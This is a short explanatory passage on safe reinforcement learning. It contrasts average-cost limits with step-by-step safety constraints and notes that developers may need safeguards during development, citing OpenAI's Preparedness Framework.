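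The learner should be safe in every episode if it acts on real streets, treats patients or uses other people's computers, or if it keeps learning after release. An expected-cost limit is suitable if occasional costs are tolerable as long as the average stays low. If a single breach does permanent damage, as with the robot arm, the user needs a limit that holds at every step.

Developers can apply the same distinction without a formal guarantee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability. Safeguards during development are appropriate for any model that could do serious harm before release.

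No algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode if nobody can specify the harm or supply enough knowledge to choose a safe first policy. The developer then has to isolate the training well enough that violations harm nobody, accept that some violations may do harm, or leave the system untrained.
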